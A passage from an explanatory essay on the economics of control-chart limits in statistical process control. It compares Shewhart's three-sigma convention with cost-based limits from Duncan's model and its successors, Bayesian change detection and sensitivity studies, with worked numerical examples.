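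Wheeler and Neave criticise a scheme much like this one, in which people first use the chart to explore a process and later refine the limits with a probability model. Following Deming, they argue that no process completely reaches the second stage. Shewhart thought that some came close enough. He showed a chart of blowing times for 136 successive samples of a type of fuse, and said that the averages stayed within their limits almost as well as draws from a normal population. He also recommended Pearson's 1935 book as "most helpful", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Pearson had misunderstood him completely.

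Pearson and Jerzy Neyman had distinguished two errors in testing a hypothesis, rejecting it when it is true and accepting it when it is false. Shewhart found these similar in form to the two mistakes people make with control charts. But he wrote that Neyman and Pearson could calculate their error rates exactly because they assumed random sampling. In a factory, someone has to find out whether the data behave like a random sample. This is a good reason to distrust a calculated error rate early on, but a weaker one after several years of stable results.

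In a 2000 paper, Woodall described disputes over process control as frequent and often very intense, and tried to resolve some of them so that practitioners and researchers could communicate better. He listed the relationship between hypothesis testing and control charting as one issue, and the role of theory and the modelling of chart performance as another. Keeping the two separate helps, because someone can use a probability model to compare the false alarms and delays at two different limits without claiming that the chart tests a hypothesis or believing that the model describes the process exactly.

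### Error rates chosen from costs

The dispute looks simpler in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Every test has a rate of false alarms and a rate of missed changes, and the mathematics of testing does not fix the balance between them. If people choose that balance by comparing expected losses, the test is an economic rule, even if they call it a probability test.

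Suppose the cheapest limit is 2.6 sigmas for one process and 3.4 sigmas for another. If both statistics are normally distributed, a statistician could describe the two charts as tests with false-alarm probabilities of 0.93 per cent and 0.07 per cent. These tests would trigger the same investigations as the economic limits.

An economic limit differs mainly from error rates that people fix by convention. Social scientists often accept a result at about two sigma, while particle physicists require five to claim a discovery. These conventions may reflect a rough sense of how serious a mistake is in each field, but they stay the same from one experiment to the next.

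An economic limit would move if the costs changed. If a company halved F by automating part of each investigation, for example, the limit would become narrower because a false alarm would cost less. A limit at one in a thousand would stay where it was, and so would a three-sigma limit used out of habit. By this test, most three-sigma charts are conventional. Even Shewhart's own practice was largely conventional, since he kept one multiple whatever the product. The experience he cited for that multiple would support a limit 0.09 sigmas further out just as well.

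Companies often have little choice but to follow a convention. Tom Hopper, another commenter on Flaig's article, wrote that in ten years of using process control at several companies he had never been able to estimate the costs of the two errors, because the data didn't exist and nobody wanted to spend time guessing.

A conventional error rate does more damage when it is applied to the wrong quantity, such as a whole chart's chance of a false alarm. BPI Consulting's *Three Sigma Limits and Control Charts* (2017) discusses an online article that treats the chart as a single test and aims to keep that chance near 5 per cent. With three-sigma limits and a normal distribution, the chance of at least one false alarm is 6.5 per cent over 25 points and 23.7 per cent over 100, so the article recommends 3.5-sigma limits for a chart with 100 points. BPI Consulting simulated 100 charts of each kind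 and found false alarms on 6 of the 25-point charts, 30 of the 100-point charts with three-sigma limits, and 6 of the 100-point charts with 3.5-sigma limits.

BPI Consulting accepted the arithmetic but rejected the advice to widen the limits on longer charts, mainly because three-sigma limits work in practice. The cost argument is a better reason to reject it. A chart with 100 points has four times as many chances of a false alarm as a chart with 25, but also four times as many chances for a shift to begin. The balance between these risks is the same at each look, so a longer record doesn't justify moving the limits. With limits at 3.5 sigmas, a two-sigma shift takes about 15 looks to detect on average, compared with about six at three sigmas. For a chart with 1,000 points, the 5 per cent rule would require limits at 4.05 sigmas, and detecting the same shift would take about 50 looks.

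### The same multiple with different distributions

Shewhart's rule uses the same multiple of sigma for every distribution, so the false-alarm probability varies, whereas a probability limit adjusts the multiple to keep that probability constant. The table shows how much the false-alarm probability can vary at three sigma. The last column compares spending on false alarms with spending under a normal distribution for the same F.

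| Distribution of the plotted statistic | Probability beyond three sigma | False alarms in 1,000 looks | Cost relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.27% | 2.7 | 1 |
| Average of 16 exponential values | 0.54% | 5.4 | 2 |
| Average of 4 exponential values | 1.03% | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Exponential | 1.8% | 18.3 | 6.8 |
| Any with a single peak | at most 4.9% | at most 49 | at most 18 |
| Any with a finite variance | at most 11.1% | at most 111 | at most 41 |

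The exponential distribution describes the time between events that happen at random at a steady rate, such as machine breakdowns. Most intervals are short and a few are very long. The standard deviation equals the average, so the upper three-sigma limit is four times the average, and the probability of a longer interval is e⁻⁴, or 1.8 per cent.

The last row is Chebyshev's inequality. The row above it comes from a sharper inequality for distributions with a single peak, which Pukelsheim (1994) credits to Vysochanskij and Petunin. Under this inequality, the probability of a value more than t sigmas from the average is at most 4/(9t²) for any t above 1.63, which is less than half of Chebyshev's bound. At t = 3, the bound is 4/81. Both rows are upper bounds, and a company is unlikely to have a process that reaches them.

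Wheeler's rule of practice in *Why Three-Sigma Limits?* is that about 99 to 100 per cent of the data lie within three standard deviations of the average, however skewed the distribution. The exponential distribution falls a little short, at 98.2 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for the normal. This difference matters economically because a company pays to investigate the points outside the limits, and the exponential puts nearly seven times as many there. If a needless investigation costs $500, 1,000 checks of a steady process cost about $1,350 in false alarms with a normal distribution and about $9,200 with an exponential one.

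NIST explains that when a distribution has a long upper tail, three-sigma limits give more than one false alarm in a thousand above the centre line and fewer below it. In the exponential case, all the false alarms fall above the centre line, because the lower limit is negative and no interval can fall below it. If breakdowns became more frequent, the intervals between them would get shorter, but no single point could signal the change.

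Plotting averages helps, but the benefit grows slowly with sample size. Shewhart was right that averages of four measurements are close to normal in the middle of the distribution, but they can be quite far from normal in the tails, as the table shows. His experiments with artificial populations couldn't have revealed much of this problem, because none of those populations had a long tail. In the rectangular and right-triangular populations, no single value lies three or more standard deviations from the average.

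The effect of widening the limits also depends on the shape of the distribution. With a normal distribution, widening them from three sigmas to four cuts false alarms by a factor of 43, while the average wait to detect a two-sigma shift grows by a factor of seven, from about 6 looks to 44. With an exponential distribution, the same change cuts false alarms by a factor of only 2.7. If a shift adds two sigmas to every value, the wait grows by the same factor, from about 7 looks to 20. Experience with nearly normal averages is therefore weak evidence for which multiple of sigma is best on a chart of single exponential values.

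JMP's *Probability Limits on Control Charts* recommends considering probability limits when the distribution of the controlled process is known and skewed. The limits give the intended false-alarm probability only if the assumed distribution is right. For example, setting limits at 3.09 sigmas for exponential data, on the assumption that the data are normal, gives a false-alarm probability of 1.7 per cent, more than eight times the intended 0.2 per cent. Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality* explains why the data may not expose such an error. If about one item in a hundred lies beyond some value, a sample of five gives no useful direct estimate of that fraction, so one has to assume the shape of the distribution.

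Sometimes the assumption is reasonable. In a note he added to a 2015 Quality Digest article, Wheeler admitted that he had somewhat overstated his case, because in some families of distributions, such as the exponential, the average or the standard deviation is enough to estimate the shape. He also warned that people use these families because they are convenient, whether or not they fit.

Even when the distribution is known, a limit set by a fixed false-alarm probability may not be the cheapest. For an exponential statistic, the upper limit must rise from three sigmas above the mean to 4.9 to bring the false-alarm probability down to the normal distribution's 0.27 per cent. A shift that adds two sigmas to every value then goes undetected for about 50 looks on average instead of seven. If one such shift begins in every 1,000 looks, the wider limit avoids about 16 needless investigations over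 those looks but lets the shift run for about 43 more. The wider limit is cheaper only if F, the cost of a needless investigation, is more than about 2.7 times M, the cost per look of an undetected shift.

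## Calculating the limit from costs

Finding the cheapest limit, rather than the cheaper of two, requires a formula for the cost at any t, which Shewhart never wrote down. The simplest version uses four numbers: F, M, s and the shift size d.

### The cost of one look

Suppose only increases matter, so the chart has a single upper limit, t sigmas above the centre line. Moving that limit changes two costs.

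The first is the cost of false alarms, which averages a(t)F per look in a steady process.

The second is the loss from shifts. Detecting a shift takes 1/w(t) looks on average, so one shift costs about M/w(t), and shifts begin at a rate of s per look. Adding the two costs gives:

cost per look ≈ a(t)F + sM / w(t)

This slightly overstates the loss, because a shift usually begins partway between two checks, so the first interval costs only about half of M. The excess is the same for every t, so it doesn't affect which limit is cheapest. The calculation also leaves out the cost of tracing and fixing a real cause, because someone has to pay it eventually wherever the limit is set.

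The formula also treats the process as steady at nearly every look. That is reasonable when s is much smaller than w(t), so that shifts end long before the next one is due. Four more assumptions simplify the calculation:

- Every shift has the same known size d, and it lasts until a point falls outside the limit.
- The search that follows a true signal always finds the cause.
- Chance variation at one look has no effect on the next.
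- The plotted statistic is normally distributed, with the same sigma before and after a shift.

Under the last assumption, a(t) is the area under a normal curve more than t sigmas above its mean, and w(t) is the area more than t − d sigmas above the mean.

### Finding the cheapest limit

Imagine moving the limit inward by a tiny distance. The false-alarm probability rises by that distance times the height of the normal curve at t, and each extra false alarm costs F. The detection probability rises by the same distance times the height of the shifted curve at t. This shortens the average wait, 1/w, by the rise in w divided by w², and each look saved is worth sM. At the cheapest limit the extra cost and the saving are equal. Setting them equal and dividing by F gives:

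K = w(t)² × exp(−dt + d²/2), where K = sM / F

The exponential term is the height of the unshifted curve divided by the height of the shifted curve, both measured at the limit. K is the loss that new shifts add at each look, relative to the cost of one needless investigation. Both factors on the right side of the equation fall as t rises, so exactly one limit minimizes cost for a given K and shift size.

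If F and M are both $500 and one three-sigma shift begins per 100 looks, K is 0.01 and the cheapest limit is 2.71 sigmas. At that limit, false alarms cost $1.68 per look and shifts cost $8.14. Moving the limit in by 0.1 sigma adds 58 cents per look in false-alarm costs and saves 47 cents in shift costs. Moving it out by 0.1 sigma saves 44 cents in false-alarm costs and adds 55 cents in shift costs.

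The two costs therefore need not be equal at the best limit. In this example, shifts cost nearly five times as much as false alarms, and $5 of the $8.14 would remain even if the first check after every shift detected it.

The table gives the cheapest multiple t for several cost ratios. The second column gives F as a multiple of the undetected loss per look.

| K | F ÷ M, with one shift per 100 looks | t for d = 1 | t for d = 2 | t for d = 3 |
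|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.002 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

For three-sigma shifts, a thousandfold change in K moves the limit by only about a sigma and a half, because the tail of the normal curve falls steeply. At the same K, larger shifts call for wider limits, since a wide limit still detects them quickly.

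Of the four inputs, d is perhaps the easiest to get wrong. The average height of the points that signalled overestimates it, because shifted points that chance pulled back inside the limit don't signal. Ho (1992), in *The Economic Design and Evaluation of Three Variables Control Charts*, describes a correction that Krishnamoorthi published in 1985. The average height of the true signals, in sigmas, should equal d plus the height of the normal curve at t − d, divided by w(t). Shewhart's two bad months for Type A averaged 3.85 sigmas above the centre line. With limits at three sigma, the correction lowers the estimated shift to about 3.1 sigmas, though two points are very little evidence.

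### The costs implied by three sigma

Setting t = 3 in the same equation gives the value of K that makes three the cheapest multiple. Anyone who uses that limit is acting as if K had this value. The table shows the value for three shift sizes and converts it into the cost of a needless investigation, again assuming one shift per 100 looks.

| Shift size d | Detection probability at t = 3 | Implied K | Implied F ÷ M | Implied F ÷ M, counting time spent shifted |
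|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.0028 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.00046 | 22 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.000042 | 235 | 135 |

For a three-sigma shift, three-sigma limits are cheapest if a needless investigation costs as much as running with an undetected fault for 3.6 intervals between looks. With hourly looks, that is a little less than half an eight-hour day, which seems plausible for many factories. For a one-sigma shift, the same limits make sense only if a needless investigation costs as much as running with the fault for several days.

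The last column corrects for the assumption that shifts are rare. At t = 3, a one-sigma shift lasts 44 looks on average, so if one shift begins in every 100 steady looks, the process is shifted nearly a third of the time. In *Control charts*, Zempléni, Véber and colleagues (2004) avoid the assumption by following four states: steady without an alarm, steady with a false alarm, shifted without an alarm, and shifted with one. They calculate how often each state occurs in the long run and attach costs to the last three. This method cuts the implied F from 235 looks to about 135 for one-sigma shifts, but hardly changes it for larger ones.

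These figures are for a single upper limit. With limits on both sides and shifts equally likely in either direction, false alarms double, but the chance of detecting a given shift barely changes. The implied K doubles and the implied F halves, to about 1.8 looks for a three-sigma shift. The earlier table works for a two-sided chart if K is halved first.

### Duncan's three choices

Besides the limit, a company usually has to decide how many items to inspect for each point and how often to plot one. In 1956 Acheson Duncan showed how to choose all three together to approximately maximise average net income for a chart of sample averages.

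Duncan's calculation follows one production cycle. The process starts in a steady state and runs until an assignable cause shifts its average. Inspectors don't sample again until the next scheduled time, and they may need several more samples before a point falls outside the limits. They then need time to measure and plot the sample, and more time to search for the cause while the process keeps running. Once they find it, a new cycle begins.

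Ho sorts the costs of a cycle into four groups: the loss from running the process while it is shifted, false alarms, searches that find a real cause, and the cost of sampling and plotting. Dividing the expected cost of a cycle by its expected length gives the expected loss per hour. Repair costs do not count as costs of the chart, because the company would have to make the repairs anyway.

Let samples of n items be taken every h hours, and let λ be the number of shifts per hour of steady running. V is the hourly loss while the process is shifted, and G is the cost of finding a real cause. Each sample costs b plus c for every item in it. Duncan's loss per hour is then:

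loss per hour = (λVB + aF/h + λG) / (1 + λB) + (b + cn)/h

B is the average number of hours for which a shift lasts:

B = h(1/w − 1/2 + λh/12) + un + R

Here u is the time to inspect one item and R is the time to find the cause. The 1/2 appears because shifts begin about halfway between samples on average, and λh/12 is a small correction to it.

The formula for the cost of one look is a special case of Duncan's formula. One look covers h hours, so s is about λh and M is Vh. If shifts are rare, multiplying Duncan's formula by h gives a(t)F + sM/w(t) plus terms that don't depend on t.

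Khanday and Singh (2016), in *Economic Design of X Control Chart under DEWMA Model*, illustrate Duncan's formula with one shift per 100 hours, an hourly loss of 100, and costs of 50 for a false alarm and 25 for finding a real cause. A sample costs 0.5 plus 0.1 per item. Inspection takes 0.05 hours per item, and finding the cause takes two hours. They fix the multiple of sigma used for the limits in advance, then list a sample size and sampling interval for each multiple. With three-sigma limits and a shift of twice the standard deviation of single items, they list samples of six every 1.56 hours.

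Minimising the full formula over all three choices gives samples of five about every 1.4 hours, with limits at 3.1 sigmas. The loss is 4.01 per hour, made up as follows:

| Cost | Per hour |
|---|---|
| Running while shifted | 2.99 |
| Sampling and plotting | 0.71 |
| Finding real causes | 0.24 |
| False alarms | 0.07 |

About 2.2 of the 2.99 comes from the time spent measuring the last sample and tracing the cause, so changing the limits can't reduce that part. A company in this position would gain more from tracing the cause faster than from any adjustment to t.

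The limit is close to Shewhart's, even though a false alarm costs only as much as the process loses in half an hour while shifted, because wide limits still detect about 92 per cent of shifts in the first sample. With samples of five, a shift of two standard deviations of single items is 4.5 sigmas on the chart. If the shift were half as large and the costs stayed the same, the cheapest plan would be to take samples of twelve about every 1.8 hours, with limits at 2.6 sigmas.

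The simple condition for the cheapest limit gives the same result as the full model here. K is 0.014 × 140 / 50, or 0.039, which is halved for a two-sided chart. With d = 4.5, the cheapest multiple is 3.1.

### When the interval is free

Khanday and Singh also derive an approximate formula for the cheapest sampling interval:

h² ≈ (aF + b + cn) / (λV(1/w − 1/2))

This has a surprising consequence for the limit. K equals λVh²/F, and putting in the cheapest h cancels both λ and V:

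K ≈ (a + (b + cn)/F) / (1/w − 1/2)

So if the hourly loss rises, a company that can choose its own interval should look more often and leave the limit almost unchanged. If the hourly loss V quadruples, the interval h halves. The chance of a shift between looks then halves and the loss per look doubles, so their product is unchanged. The limit depends instead on the size of the shift and on the cost of a sample relative to that of a false alarm.

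Some published results fit this. Zempléni and colleagues chose the limit and the interval together. When they let shifts vary in size, their best limit depended strongly on the average shift size and only weakly on the cost of an undetected shift. The result doesn't apply where something else sets the interval, as with Shewhart's monthly inspection reports, and the limit should then be narrower when M or s is higher.

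### Later versions of the model

Duncan used approximations to find his optimum. In *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts*, Goel, Jain and Wu (1968) replaced them with an algorithm that solves one equation for the sample size and control limit and another for the sampling interval. They claim in their abstract to find the exact optimum, while Ho calls the model still approximate. Both descriptions are fair, because the algorithm finds the exact minimum of a formula that approximates the length of a cycle.

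Other writers changed the assumptions behind the formula. Some assumed the process stops during a search, some added the cost of repairs, and their notation varied. In 1986 Lorenzen and Vance combined these versions into one model. According to Ho, it has twelve cost and operating parameters, the same three choices as Duncan's, and two switches, one for whether production continues during a search and one for whether it continues during a repair.

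Murthy and Rambabu (1997), in *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts*, use the same two switches. In their equations, if production stops during a search, every false alarm lengthens the cycle and F has to include the lost output. If production continues, false alarms don't lengthen the cycle, but a real fault goes on causing losses until someone finds it. Ho reports that Panagos, Heikes and Montgomery compared the two cases in 1985 and found that stopping the process led to larger samples, longer intervals and wider limits. A higher F would widen the limits in the simple model too.

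Lorenzen and Vance kept two of Duncan's assumptions. The first is that there is one assignable cause, which always produces a shift of the same size. Real processes have many causes. Duncan extended his model to several causes in 1971, and according to Murthy and Rambabu, he and others found that a single cause with a weighted average shift gave nearly the same answer. Ho describes a later model by Tagaras and Lee that did significantly better than a single-cause model by using several sets of limits, each matched to a different size of shift and a different repair. Averaging the shifts probably works well enough when every signal leads to the same search, but less well when large and small shifts call for different responses.

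The second assumption is that a shift is equally likely however long the process has been running, which isn't true of a cutting tool that wears out. Zou (2000), in *An economic Shewhart control chart adjustment strategy for the twenty-first century*, considers a process in which a shift becomes more likely the longer it has run without one, and lets the limits narrow after a certain number of samples. Limits also narrow in the simple model when shifts are more frequent. With three-sigma shifts and F equal to M, raising the shift rate from one in 100 looks to two in 100 narrows the cheapest limit from 2.7 sigmas to 2.5. Zou found that changing the limits was cheaper than keeping one fixed pair only for some combinations of costs. Ho describes another remedy, proposed by Banerjee and Rahim in 1988, which keeps the limits fixed and shortens the interval between looks as the process ages, so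 that the chance of a shift in each interval stays constant.

### Charts of the fraction defective

Economic models for p-charts have the same structure. *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts* sets the sample size, control limit and sampling interval to minimise the expected cost per unit of product. This includes the costs of sampling, of investigating and correcting the process, and of making defective product. The model allows for several out-of-control states.

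Inspectors count defectives in whole numbers, so the limit can move only in steps, and one chooses it by comparing each possible rule with the next. For Shewhart's Type A, three-sigma limits mean investigating an average month if it has at least 13 defectives. Lowering the threshold to 12 would raise the false-alarm probability by 0.46 percentage points. If the fault to be caught is a doubling of the defect rate, it would also cut the average wait to detect it from 3.9 months to 2.8. The lower threshold is cheaper if K is above about 0.0041. Raising the threshold to 14 is cheaper if K is below about 0.00097.

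Between those two values, three sigma is the cheapest rule for Type A. For Type B, where three sigma means at least five defectives, the range is about 0.0013 to 0.012. If doublings began once in 100 months, three sigma would be cheapest when a needless investigation cost as much as 2.4 to 10 months of undetected loss for Type A, or 0.8 to 8 months for Type B. These ranges overlap, so one multiple could have been cheapest for both products even though Type B gives nearly five times as many false alarms. Shewhart had no such calculation, but it gives some support to his use of one multiple for both.

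Murthy and Rambabu designed charts for two Indian foundries, using some measured inputs and some assumed ones. Cast sole plates were normally 5.85 per cent defective, and the chart was meant to detect a shift to 9.06 per cent. The shift began once in every 30 hours of steady running and cost 361 rupees an hour. This hourly cost, M, was the production rate multiplied by the cost of a casting and the rise in the fraction defective. A false alarm cost 500 rupees. Their program gave samples of 28 every 1.33 hours, with a limit at 2.14 sigmas. For cylinder liners it gave samples of 32 every 0.39 hours, with a limit at 2.41 sigmas.

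Both limits are narrower than Shewhart's, as expected for frequent shifts of only about three quarters of a sigma. But the charts can't be as precise as the two decimal places imply. With 28 plates in a sample, any multiple from 1.9 to 2.7 means investigating at five defectives. With 32 liners, any multiple from 2.4 to 3.2, including Shewhart's three, also means investigating at five.

### Updating the probability of a shift

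With the charts described so far, each decision depends only on the latest point. Two successive points just inside the limit lead to no action, although together they are stronger evidence of a shift than one point just outside it. Bayesian methods also use the earlier points, by updating the probability of a shift after each point.

The condition for the cheapest limit already contains most of this idea. It can be rearranged as:

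F = (s/w) × exp(dt − d²/2) × (M/w)

New shifts begin at a rate of s per look and last 1/w looks, so before anyone sees the latest point, the odds that a shift is present are roughly s/w. The exponential term is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable a point at t is with a shift than without one. Multiplying s/w by this ratio gives the updated odds after seeing the point. M/w is the loss that a shift would go on to cause if nobody acted on this signal. At the cheapest limit, the updated odds times this loss equal the cost of a needless search.

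In the example with F and M both at $500 and a limit at 2.71 sigmas, the prior odds that there is something to find are 0.016, and the likelihood ratio at the limit is 37.7. The odds at the limit are therefore 0.61, a probability of 38 per cent. It pays to investigate a point exactly on this limit, even though the investigation will find nothing 62 per cent of the time.

A Bayesian rule replaces the fixed starting odds with odds based on the points already seen. Suppose that someone has just checked the same process and found it steady, and that the next point is 2.5 sigmas above the centre line:

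1. The chance that a shift has begun since the check is 0.01, which is odds of 0.0101.
2. The likelihood ratio for a three-sigma shift is exp(3 × 2.5 − 4.5), or 20.1.
3. The new odds are 0.0101 × 20.1 = 0.203, a probability of 17 per cent.

With a limit at 2.71, an undetected shift would run for another 1.63 looks on average. Waiting is better because investigating now would save 0.17 × 1.63 × $500, or about $137, while the expected cost of a needless search is 0.83 × $500, or about $416.

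Suppose the next point is at 2.2 sigmas. Allowing for a new shift since the last look raises the probability of a shift from 16.9 to 17.7 per cent, or odds of 0.215. The likelihood ratio is 8.17, so the odds become 1.76 and the probability 64 per cent. Waiting for one more look has an expected cost of 0.64 × $500, or about $319, compared with $181 for the risk of a needless search. Investigating is therefore cheaper, although neither point crossed the limit. If the second point had been on the centre line instead, the probability would have fallen to about 0.2 per cent.

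The second decision was easy because one more look would already cost more than the search was expected to waste. In closer cases, the answer depends on how long a shift would run if nobody acted now, which depends on what people would do at later looks. Girshick and Rubin (1952) worked on this problem in *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model*, four years before Duncan's paper. Their process moves between four states with known probabilities, and two of the states are states of repair. For a stated income function, they derived integral equations that give the best rule.

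Shiryaev (1963) proved in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* that, for a chosen false-alarm probability, the method with the shortest average delay is to track the updated probability that a change has occurred. A company can choose the false-alarm probability by comparing F with M.

These calculations require a value for the shift rate s, and a new process has no records to estimate it from. *State-of-the-art in change-point detection* (2011) contrasts the Bayesian approach, which treats the time of the change as random, with a minimax approach, which treats it as unknown but not random. A minimax rule is designed for the worst case, so it doesn't need s, but it also can't make use of s when good records are available to estimate it.

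Studies disagree about how much money is saved by using the earlier points. Zempléni and colleagues compared their best ordinary chart with a CUSUM chart, which adds up deviations from the target over successive looks. The CUSUM chart cut total costs by between 5 and 25 per cent, and it saved more when shifts were rare or false alarms expensive. Ho reports that in 1977 Chiu and Cheung found CUSUM charts only slightly better than ordinary ones. Zempléni and colleagues included shifts as small as 0.35 and 0.65 sigmas and judged single observations. Under those conditions one point gives the least information, so earlier points help most. A company that can afford larger samples gets some of the same benefit from an ordinary chart.

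## Whether three sigma is close enough to the cheapest limit

Three sigma is rarely the exact optimum, since the cheapest multiple ranges from about 1.2 to 3.7 across ordinary costs and shift sizes. Its defenders can argue that if cost changes slowly near its minimum, using a slightly wrong multiple everywhere may lose less money than it would cost to calculate a separate limit for each process. Shewhart needed something like this to be true to justify one multiple for every chart, but he never checked it.

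### The penalty for keeping three sigma

The table uses the simple model with a single upper limit. K is the loss that new shifts add at each look, divided by the cost of a needless investigation, and F is $500. All columns except the last assume three-sigma shifts.

| K | Cheapest t | Cost per look at cheapest t | Cost per look at t = 3 | Penalty | Extra cost over 360 looks | Penalty for two-sigma shifts |
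|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | $70.19 | $100.67 | 43% | $11,000 | 206% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | $9.82 | $10.67 | 9% | $306 | 75% |
| 0.002 | 3.1 | $2.65 | $2.67 | 1% | $8 | 19% |
| 0.0001 | 3.7 | $0.26 | $0.77 | 199% | $186 | 31% |

At K = 0.002, three sigma is clearly close enough. It costs $8 a year more than the cheapest limit, which is less than it would cost to discuss a better one. For three-sigma shifts, the extra cost stays under 10 per cent for any K from 0.001 to 0.01. With one shift per 100 looks, that range covers every process in which a needless investigation costs between one and ten times the running loss M.

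For two-sigma shifts, a similar range lies lower, at K from about 0.0002 to 0.001, which requires a needless investigation to cost 10 to 50 times M. Cost is flat near the optimum for both kinds of process, but three sigma is near the optimum for different costs in each.

When three sigma is too narrow, as at K = 0.0001, the waste is large as a percentage but limited in dollars. A company can waste at most the whole cost of its false alarms, which is 0.00135F per look, or $243 over 360 looks. That ceiling depends on the distribution, and would be about $3,300 with an exponential statistic. When three sigma is too wide, the waste has no such ceiling, because it grows with the running loss. For three-sigma shifts, the percentage still can't go much above 100, since the chart needs only two looks on average to find the shift and no limit can find it in less than one. The percentage can be far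 higher for smaller shifts, which take longer to find.

The percentages also depend on which other costs the total includes. If plotting each point costs $10, the 9 per cent penalty at K = 0.01 falls to 4 per cent, although the company still loses the same 85 cents per look. A study that includes the costs of sampling, repairs and the time to trace a cause will therefore show a flatter curve than one that includes only the costs the limit affects.

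### Duncan's examples

Fuller models include such costs and also let the company adjust its sample size and sampling interval. Goel and colleagues drew contours of the loss in Duncan's model to examine how sensitive the minimum is. Ho recalculated 22 of the 25 numerical examples Duncan published in 1956. The cheapest limits range from 1.4 to 3.7 sigma, and 13 of the 22 are within half a sigma of three.

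The next table compares the lowest loss in five of these examples with the loss when a company uses three-sigma limits (t = 3) and the best sample size and interval for them. The lowest losses are Ho's, and the losses at t = 3 come from putting that value into Duncan's formula.

| Example | Cheapest t | Lowest loss per hour | Loss per hour at t = 3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 3.1 | 4.01 | 4.02 | 0.1% |
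| Searches cost a tenth as much | 2.2 | 3.61 | 3.71 | 3% |
| Searches cost ten times as much | 3.7 | 6.37 | 6.85 | 8% |
| Small shifts, high running loss | 2.1 | 13.56 | 15.62 | 15% |
| Each item costs 100 times as much to inspect | 1.4 | 9.87 | 12.51 | 27% |

The penalty for using three-sigma limits is below 5 per cent in 16 of the 22 examples and 27 per cent at worst. This is much better than the simple model suggests, partly because of the common costs and partly because the company can compensate by changing how it samples. In the last row, the cheapest plan inspects one item every 4.7 hours. With three-sigma limits, the company would do better to inspect four items about every eight hours, because a larger sample makes a shift more likely to cross the wider limit. This supports Shewhart's practice of adapting the sample size instead of the multiple, although the costs in Duncan's examples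 are only illustrative.

The sampling interval often matters more than the limit. In the basic case, the usual plan of samples of five every hour with three-sigma limits costs 4.12 an hour. Changing only the limit to its best value lowers the cost to 4.09, while keeping three sigma and sampling every 1.4 hours lowers it to 4.02. In one of the small-shift examples, the usual plan costs 1.87 an hour, including 1.00 for sampling, against a minimum total of 0.83. Three-sigma limits with a sensible sample size and interval would cost 0.90.

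Murthy and Rambabu blame three-sigma limits and convenient sampling for "deplorable" cost penalties on charts that count defectives. They examine two charts from a foundry. For cylinder liners, the penalty is zero because three sigma leads to the same decisions as their calculated limit. For sole plates, three sigma means waiting for six defectives instead of five before investigating. If tracing the fault takes no time, late detection and false alarms then cost nearly 200 rupees an hour instead of about 110. The process shift is small for the sole plates, and the company can't make up for the wider limit if its sample stays at 28 plates.

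### Errors in the estimates

A calculated limit depends on the accuracy of its inputs. Ho tested this on Duncan's basic case by making all nine inputs wrong by 30 per cent, some too high and some too low, in twelve combinations. He found the cheapest plan for each wrong set, then calculated its cost under the true values. The twelve plans cost between 4 and 18 per cent more than the optimum. The worst took samples of three where five were needed.

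The usual plan costs 2.8 per cent more than the optimum in the same case, which makes it cheaper than all twelve calculated plans. But the basic case happens to suit the rule of thumb. In the small-shift example, the usual plan more than doubles the cost, so even a badly wrong calculation could give a cheaper plan.

When K is used only to set the limit, the estimate can be quite far off before it matters. Suppose shifts are three sigmas and the true K is 0.002. A company that overestimates or underestimates K by a factor of two loses 3 or 4 per cent. If its estimate is off by a factor of ten, it loses 30 per cent when the estimate is too low and nearly 60 per cent when it is too high. Using three sigma amounts to estimating K at 0.0028, the value at which three sigma is the cheapest limit. A company should therefore calculate its own limit if it knows enough about its costs to improve on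 that estimate, and for many processes a rough guess at F, M and s would be enough to tell whether it can.

Published sensitivity studies don't all measure the loss from using a plan other than the cheapest. *Trade-Off Analysis vs. Constrained Optimization with an Economic Control Chart Model* (1994) builds on an earlier study in which Simpson and Keats varied the inputs of Lorenzen and Vance's model. Changing four of them by 10 per cent in either direction (the shift rate, the shift size and the costs of running with and without a shift) moved the minimum cost over a range of 24 per cent. The other eight moved it by only 7 per cent. These figures don't isolate the loss from a poor plan, because a process with more frequent shifts costs more to run even with a perfect chart. Ho's method, which applies the wrong plan to the true costs, comes closer to what a company wants to know.

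### Objections to calculated limits

William Woodall criticised economic design in a 1986 letter to the journal *Technometrics*. As Simpson and Keats summarise it, he objected that the calculated charts may give too many false alarms, which lead people to overadjust the process, and that they are needlessly insensitive to small shifts. He also thought the charts conflict with Deming's insistence on tight control and leave out what managers and workers can do to change the costs and times in the model.

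If a false alarm usually leads someone to change a good setting, F has to include the cost of the defective output this overadjustment causes, and the cheapest limit moves outward. This answers the objection only if someone counts that output, and a company that records F as an hour of an engineer's time won't.

Lost trust is harder to include in the cost model. Baudin (2024) argues that the ratio of true to false alarms is what matters, because people stop believing a chart when the ratio is too low, but the model leaves this ratio out. With K = 0.1 and three-sigma shifts, the cheapest limit is 2.1 sigmas both when one shift begins per 100 looks and M is ten times F, and when one begins per 10,000 looks and M is a thousand times F. Yet 37 per cent of signals are true in the first case, and only about one in 170 in the second. The needless searches in the second case may all be worth their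 cost, but a team is unlikely to keep searching properly after a hundred of them.

If the team ignores some signals at random, it spends less on false alarms, but shifts last longer. At K = 0.1, once the team ignores more than about 35 per cent of the signals from the 2.1-sigma limit, that limit is no longer cheaper than a three-sigma limit with every signal investigated. So a company that narrows its limits should check that people still investigate the signals. Woodall's objection is strongest here, because the model assumes that every signal gets the same search.

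Baudin also notes that a false alarm immediately sends a team looking for a problem that doesn't exist, while a missed alarm may cause defects only later, and that people who prevent disasters risk being accused of overreacting. A company that sets its limits based on complaints will probably overestimate F and set them too wide.

The objection about Deming seems weaker because, as Simpson and Keats point out, he developed a cost model for sampling inspection himself. Woodall's point about managers and workers is a good reason to recalculate the limit, because if they remove causes and shifts become rarer, K falls and the cheapest limit widens.

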